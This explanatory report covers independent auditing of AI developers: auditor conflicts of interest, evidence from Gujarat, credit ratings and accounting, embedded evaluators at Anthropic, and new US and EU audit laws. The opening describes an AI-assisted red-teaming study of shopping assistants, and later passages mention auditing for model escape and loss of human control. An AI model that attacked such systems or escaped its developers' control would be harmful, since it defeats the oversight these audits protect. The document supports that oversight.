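Keeping a person in charge of an AI-assisted audit does not ensure independent judgement. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures in AI shopping assistants, both with and without AI help. With help, their average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the AI's judgement of what counted as a failure, and submitted the reports it drafted with few changes.

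Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who would have to act on such reports. The professionals wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing models.

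## Can an auditor stay independent of the company that pays?

An auditor with access can find faults, but must also be willing to report them. In most commercial AI audits, the audited company hires the auditor, who usually wants to be hired again. Factories, banks and listed companies have bought audits on these terms for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### How the fee can bias an audit

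A company that sells hiring software might want an audit to show its customers. It asks several auditing firms for offers and can favour one known for being easy to work with. The contract sets the scope, so the company can submit its best product and leave out the others. It pays the fee, may comment on the draft report, and decides a year later whether to use the same firm again.

If strict audit firms lose clients and lenient ones gain them, the market becomes more lenient even when no auditor takes a bribe and every auditor believes its own reports.

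A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to be lenient can be. An auditing firm makes a profit of $100,000 on each yearly audit. The client has a 50% chance of returning after each audit if the firm is strict and a 90% chance if it is lenient. With a constant chance p, the expected number of further audits is p / (1 − p), which is 1 for the strict firm and 9 for the lenient one. Leniency is worth eight extra audits, or $800,000. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the leniency, the penalty must exceed $8 million to make strictness more profitable. A remedy can weaken the link between findings and repeat business, reduce the profit at stake, or raise the chance of discovery or the penalty.

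Control over an audit's scope can affect the auditor's independence as much as the fee does. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of HireVue, a hiring-software company, in which the auditors reviewed the documentation for only one of its job assessments and did not test its data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. The auditors of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, called their method a "cooperative audit" and let the company help frame the questions. Raji and colleagues argue that if the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal one.

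### From a lenient audit to audit-washing

A lenient audit can be worse than none, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to stop asking questions. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how this happened with privacy. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against it in the same period. In some of those cases, it appeared to have broken federal wiretapping law.

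The payment may not have been the only reason Google passed. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so even an independent assessor could have passed Google if those goals were modest.

Paid auditors do sometimes criticize their clients. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In its final report, in 2020, her team called the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump one of several "significant setbacks for civil rights". An auditor with a public reputation has more to lose from a whitewash than a little-known firm does. But the audit covered only the United States, though Facebook faced serious criticism over its conduct elsewhere at the time.

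### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to have a certified auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution control board. The factories chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the board, that tested a different arrangement.

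They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under the new arrangement. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

- Each plant received a randomly assigned auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random selection of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
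- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to those of the engineers.

The engineers also took measurements at plants that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors had picked a number that passed.

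Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from weeding out dishonest firms.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest average effect. Most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the board once it received accurate readings.

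Raji and colleagues reasonably cite the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the auditee doesn't pay them. But the trial's researchers changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without random assignment or back-checks.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises outside factories. Raji and colleagues report that vehicle owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one and are less likely to return to a station that fails them.

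The remedy carries over best to audits that produce a number someone else can recalculate. Many employers use hiring tools, and several firms can audit these tools, so an authority could assign auditors at random. A second team could then recompute the impact ratios from the same records. It would also have to check the records, because a company could give both teams the same misleading data.

Frontier AI is a harder case than chimney emissions, which an engineer can measure and compare with a legal limit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also seldom make standardised safety claims that can be clearly verified or refuted. If two evaluators disagree about such a risk, that doesn't prove the first was lenient. The developer may also have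 changed the model between the two evaluations.

Random assignment of auditors worked with hundreds of plants in Gujarat, but it would be harder to use for frontier AI because there are only a few developers and not many teams able to assess them. The plants cut their pollution because their regulator could punish them. An honest AI audit that goes only to the company's management would not create the same pressure.

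### What finance adds

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred among the bonds that created the greatest conflict of interest, which were those expected to bring higher fees or those with weaker credit.

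The timing makes a coincidence less likely, although this isn't a randomised trial. The comparison shows that ratings became more favourable once the issuer was the customer, but not which agency's ratings were more accurate.

The financial crisis made the stakes clear. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011), Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. Poor models and the collapse in house prices contributed to the downgrades, so the 83% does not measure bias alone.

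In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and Raji and colleagues note that many people blame this partly on Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client. The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

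The PCAOB's inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence supported the firm's opinion. They found insufficient evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates don't represent all audits, because the inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones. An unsupported opinion can also still be correct. But the rates are high for a profession with detailed standards, licences and more than 20 years of public inspection.

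Inspection does seem to help. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, and a study cited by Raji and colleagues found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it couldn't.

### The remedies and their weaknesses

Raji and colleagues compared how audit systems in fields such as finance, health, food and transport choose their targets, protect auditors' independence, give auditors access, set professional standards and deal with the results. Every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Wherever auditees chose and paid their auditors, the auditors needed accreditation. Only a minority of the systems required auditor rotation.

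Central assignment is the most direct remedy, because an auditor can't win business through leniency if the company being audited doesn't choose its auditor. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body make the choice. Anthropic (2026) published proposals for federal regulation in June, and according to The Decoder, they include a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers shopping for the most lenient one. Whoever assigns auditors has to know which ones are competent. A random draw could send a specialist in hiring bias to assess the risk of biological weapons, while an official who picks auditors becomes a target for lobbying. Auditors with guaranteed work may also get lazy, which is a reason to combine assignment with back-checks.

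With pooled fees, auditees pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors. This achieves little if the auditee can still choose the auditor, because its choice still determines who gets paid. Someone must also set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will do less thorough work. If a handful of large developers supply nearly all the money, they may gain influence over the fund.

Rotating auditors limits how friendly an auditor and a client can become. Raji and colleagues report that in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But the evidence that compulsory rotation helps is mixed. One study of the Sarbanes–Oxley rule requiring a change of lead audit partner found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change. A new auditor also has to learn how the client works, which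 could take months at an AI developer. And because few teams are qualified, they would soon run out of clients they hadn't already audited.

Banning auditors from consulting reduces the profit they stand to lose by displeasing a client. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later. Vehicle-testing stations with more to sell were more willing to pass cars that should have failed. Another study found no such effect on expert reports about takeovers, so the size of the problem varies. For AI, a strict ban could drive out many current auditors, who often rely on consulting for part of their income. Auditors would also still have a reason to please the client, who pays the audit fee.

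Accreditation tests whether auditors are competent and have rules against conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for matters such as auditors' skills and impartiality at bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. But a management system consists of the policies and procedures a company uses to govern AI, so an accredited body can certify a company without showing that any particular model is safe or fair. Gujarat's auditors held certificates too, and most of the plants that broke the particle limit still passed. A state register of auditors would have the same weakness if nobody checked their work.

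An audit standards board could do that checking. Raji and colleagues want one for AI, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest body, with the power to set standards and discipline auditors. It would need inspectors who understand AI at least as well as the auditors do, and it can't enforce standards that haven't been written yet. Oversight also reduces the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Quality improved because those that left were generally worse than those that stayed, but there are far fewer AI auditors to lose.

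Auditor liability raises the penalty for a false report by letting people who relied on it sue. But it is hard to hold auditors to a standard of care while experts disagree about what a careful AI audit involves. Auditors might also protect themselves by adding so many caveats that nobody could rely on their reports. A small firm can't pay for a very large harm, so raising the penalty beyond what it can pay has no further effect on it. Andersen's collapse after its conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court later overturned, reduced the world's five largest accounting firms to four and left companies with even less choice of auditor.

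The strongest evidence supports assigning auditors centrally and back-checking their work. Consulting bans, accreditation and liability each leave the company free to look for a more lenient auditor, and they would probably work best as additions to central assignment and back-checks.

### Outside evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access rather than yearly contracts (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to the plan immediately and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

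Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the outside evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material.

Permanent access solves some problems of short external tests but brings the auditor much closer to the company being audited. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who get a desk and join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A finance study cited by Raji and colleagues gives this fear some support. It found that credit rating teams were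 less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as an example, was too close to Anthropic to begin with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank can't send him away.

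The critics' other main worry is redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Amodei answers that Anthropic cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This protects the evaluators' conclusions better than their evidence, since much of what they would cite about a model's training is proprietary and could still be redacted.

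In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that AI companies not own, govern or have other significant business with the evaluating organisations, and that no reward depend on the findings. They also want companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic adopted similar criteria in October, which say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

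Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations have ties to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move between the two. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he examines the Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, and argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. The evaluator also knows that he may not be invited again if his report is harsh.

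That last incentive creates the same conflict of interest as a fee. An evaluator who takes no money from a company still needs its permission to access its models, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models can't do much without that access. A rule against equity or payment doesn't remove this dependence.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. Regular reports would make it harder for a company to let a bad result be forgotten. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Apollo Research is an evaluator, so it has some experience of poor terms and an interest in improving them.

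Six METR employees began work at Anthropic in October, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). On November 5 METR published two reports that offer a first test of the critics' fears. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably have left out the second finding.

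The fear about redaction turned out to be more justified. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

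One month is too short to show whether the evaluators will become more lenient as they settle in, and a voluntary promise can't guarantee that the terms will last. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge in September, but that OpenAI didn't mention this when it announced its more limited agreements in November. That same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators. A legal duty could stop a company from ending access after a bad report, but evaluators would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it could choose them.

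## What do audit laws and voluntary pledges require?

Anthropic has outside evaluators because it agreed to, but a law can make outside audits mandatory. New York City's hiring-audit law and the EU's Digital Services Act already require them for some employers and online platforms. In 2026 Illinois extended the requirement to frontier AI developers, California set rules for auditors, and Virginia ordered a study of whether to license them. The EU's AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems, though the company that makes the system often does the checking. Six AI companies promised outside audits in an accord with the White House.

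| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a check | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Providers of listed systems and of AI in some regulated products | Companies that train and deploy frontier models, by voluntary promise |
| Who carries it out | An outside auditor that the developer chooses | State-designated IVOs and registered auditors | Often the provider; for some systems, an outside body | An internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator |
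| Baseline | The Act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | State law | The Act's rules on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy | Whether the company's controls work |
| Access | Everything "reasonably necessary" | No right of access | For outside bodies: documents, data and, if needed, the model | Left to the companies |
| What comes out | A summary and a redacted report, both public | A report to the auditee; public information about auditors | For most listed systems, a public declaration and any certificate | Reports to a committee of the board |
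| After a bad result | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke certain duties | No set penalty for the auditee | No lawful sale until the provider fixes the fault; large fines | The company should fix the fault |
| Dates | Audits from 1 January 2028 | IVO criteria by 1 January 2028; register from 1 January 2029 | 2 December 2027 for listed systems; 2 August 2028 for products | Signed 29 September 2026 |

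### Illinois: a yearly audit for the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says all three laws share one template. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent third party every year.

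The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. From 2027 they must file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

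From the same date, each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must also comply with its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

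The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements. The report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, and list the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor must sign it. The same part of the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would also have to consider any contradictions they find between the company's public claims about safety and its records.

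In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious form of bias, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer to win next year's contract. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, Illinois doesn't assign auditors or send anyone to repeat their work. It also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically.

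The law lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. It isn't clear whether "materials" includes the model itself. An auditor who wanted to test whether the model's safeguards survive fine-tuning might have to argue that the test was necessary for judging compliance.

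Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material it cut and why. METR was able to comment on the cuts at Anthropic, but here the auditor gets no explicit right to do so. Surprisingly, the state's attorney general and emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted report. Another clause keeps any unredacted copies they hold secret, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, but the developer doesn't have to provide it on request.

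The law sets no penalty for a bad audit report itself. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, and a court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue. Even for a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least that much, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough one. Embarrassment may be a stronger incentive, since the report is public and lists where the developer departed from its framework.

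The audit is also scheduled by date rather than by model release. A developer could finish an audit in January and release a far more capable model in February. It would have to publish its own risk summary at release, but the next audit might not happen for many months.

### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, describes as a framework for independent audits. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly allows developers to operate without an audit or an IVO, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) gives the impression that audits are now mandatory.

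SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become a designated IVO. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, methods and independence. An IVO must be free of control by the company it assesses. It may charge that company a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend an IVO, for example for misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. The AI industry will help set the standards for its auditors, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

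A company might still volunteer for an audit because, in a lawsuit over harm done by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. However, a jury may give a certificate from a state-designated body more weight than it should.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in the state without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An ethics-based audit that checks a system only against a company's ethical principles therefore seems not to require registration.

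The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- Auditors can't take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. The audit fee alone doesn't count.
- They can't audit a system or process that they materially helped to design or run.
- A firm can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the auditee in the past 12 months.
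- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the auditee during the audit.

An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the audited organization for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such ban, so an auditor could apply for a job there immediately after the audit.

The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and nobody has to publish it. The report must state the audit's limits, including any material gaps in access, and suggest remedies for faults where appropriate. It is useful to the company's directors, and to customers if the company shares it. Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can remove an offender from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints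 against them.

Virginia has gone the least far. Its bill, HB 797, began as a plan for state licences (Virginia Public Access Project, *HB797*, 2026). The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, urged legislators to reject it because there was no clear evidence that it would make the public safer. That objection has some force because few studies have measured harm before and after an AI audit, but the lack of evidence is also a reason to try audits and measure the results.

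Virginia legislators settled for a study of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which was approved on 8 April and took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and whether the risks can be measured well enough to support one. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider licensing. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists a reporting deadline of 1 November and a budget of $25,000. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports audits, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid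 the foundation for third-party audits*).

### The EU: which systems can their makers check?

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Under Article 43, the kind of system determines whether an outsider has to be involved.

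The provider alone does the assessment for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The provider of a tool that screens job applicants would check its own quality management system and technical documents, sign a declaration that the tool conforms, attach the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and register the tool in an EU database.

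Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, are the exception on the list. Their provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, an outside notified body must do the assessment. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

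AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices or lifts follows a third route. It counts as high-risk only if the product's safety law requires an outside assessment, and that assessment then covers the AI too.

A notified body can examine the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model, including its parameters. It may not offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so it still has an incentive under EU rules to look for a lenient one. For listed systems, a certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. Changes that a learning system makes after launch don't count as substantial if the provider planned for them and described them in the original documents.

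If a system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives reasons, and the provider can't lawfully sell the system until it fixes the problem. National authorities can also order a system off the market. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, a much larger threat than the one in Illinois.

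The provider of an unfair hiring tool is the first to assess it, and may be the only one to do so before launch. The public can see the provider's declaration but not the assessment behind it, so a rejected applicant depends on a regulator or researcher to investigate further.

In 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone the requirements for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They did so mainly because the harmonised standards and other support for companies weren't ready.

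### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

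1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
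4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

Many large companies already divide the work similarly. The second and fourth layers make particular people responsible for following up on the auditor's findings, which many audit schemes don't do.

But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws, and that Amodei called it just "a start".

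Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, identified a more specific weakness. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, for example if one hired a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required accreditation, but her criticism still holds. AB 1405 shows that legislators can write at least a basic definition.

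### Bills that could change the rules

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) presents AB 1, a bill proposed on 7 December 2026, when the California legislature opened its new session. Under the bill, the state would assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. Companies would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

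State assignment would stop developers from picking a friendly evaluator, which Illinois still allows. The scheme's resemblance to the Gujarat experiment would still depend on who paid the evaluators and whether anyone rechecked their findings. The bill also defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which the Illinois revenue test could exclude.

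Outside evaluators' findings would also carry more weight. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. No law already passed in Illinois, California or Virginia connects an outside evaluator so closely to an authority that can stop a model.

A companion bill, SB 27, would have developers report each month how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). This task is much narrower than judging whether a model is safe. It is also easier to do well, because computing hours can be counted, although someone would still have to decide which research counts as safety work.

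A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with California's proposals, and it might also displace the Illinois audits before or soon after they begin. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. The Illinois law lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if the state has designated that law as equivalent. The state can do this only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict in substance.

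### Ethics, catastrophe or a company's own promises?

All these measures have moral aims, but none creates an ethics-based audit in the full sense. Illinois comes closest to auditing developers' promises. The legislature chose to cover only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The harm must come about through weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous attack or crime, or a model that escapes control. Discrimination, loss of privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots aren't covered. The developer decides how much risk of the covered harms is acceptable.

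Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" for such a model. If both release equally dangerous models of this kind, the first has broken its framework and could be fined, while the second may receive an audit report that finds no violations. Floridi's objection to ethics shopping therefore also applies to safety frameworks, and the Illinois law may even reward developers more for limiting their promises than for building safer models. Developers must publicly address ten subjects, which limits this problem because rivals and critics can compare the frameworks, but an auditor has no authority to fail a company for weak thresholds.

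The EU's baseline has the most ethical content. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and its requirements for human oversight, transparency and checks for biased data correspond to the principles of autonomy, explicability and justice. It doesn't require beneficence; a provider has to control a system's risks but needn't show that the system benefits anyone. The Act also sets no general minimum standard for fairness, so a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.61 wouldn't automatically fail. Its provider would have to show that it had looked for bias and taken appropriate steps, and would usually assess its own compliance.

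California's covered audits include ethical requirements only where other state laws contain them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 813 also counted assessments under an "advanced safety standard" as an alternative to checking compliance with state law. The enacted definition dropped this alternative, although IVOs will still need expertise in assessing risks. The White House accord focuses on dangerous abilities and loss of control, and lets the companies decide what "working" controls should achieve.

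For these reasons, the first Illinois reports may show whether paid outside auditors are willing to criticise the largest developers in public, but they can't show whether audits based on ethical principles would have caught more problems.

### Who would do the audits?

The Illinois law requires a rare combination of qualifications. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Accounting firms know the standards, while research groups such as METR and Apollo Research know the models. Desai thinks that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Bramwell (2026) exaggerates the problem in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column published two weeks after the governor signed the law, by complaining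 that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

The main difficulty is finding qualified, independent auditors rather than the number of audits, because few developers are likely to meet the Illinois thresholds. Each audit could occupy a whole team for months, and the people best qualified to do it have often worked for the developers or may want to. Every rule against conflicts of interest therefore reduces the number of eligible auditors. A developer with only two or three credible firms to choose from would find it hard to switch to a more lenient auditor, but also hard to replace one that does poor work.

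There is also little agreement on what competent auditors should do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted" standards, but none exist yet for frontier safety. An audit firm could therefore follow ordinary auditing practice perfectly and still use a weak test for biological risk.

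The timetable makes this worse because California's criteria for IVOs are not due until the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and California's register opens a year after that. The first Illinois auditors may have to start with little official guidance from either state. Partnerships could fill some of the gap. Desai points to a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a certification body, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The service is for companies that sell or use agents, however, and judging whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control would take much rarer skills.

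## Have outside audits changed what companies do?

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but outsiders have been auditing other AI systems for about a decade. Some did so without the company's consent, and companies hired others because the law required it. The auditors who worked without consent have the clearer record of changing products, although that record depends on a few famous cases.

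### Gender Shades and its sequel

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classifies people by gender from photographs. They had black-box access to products from Microsoft and IBM and to Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Because the usual test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, they assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type.

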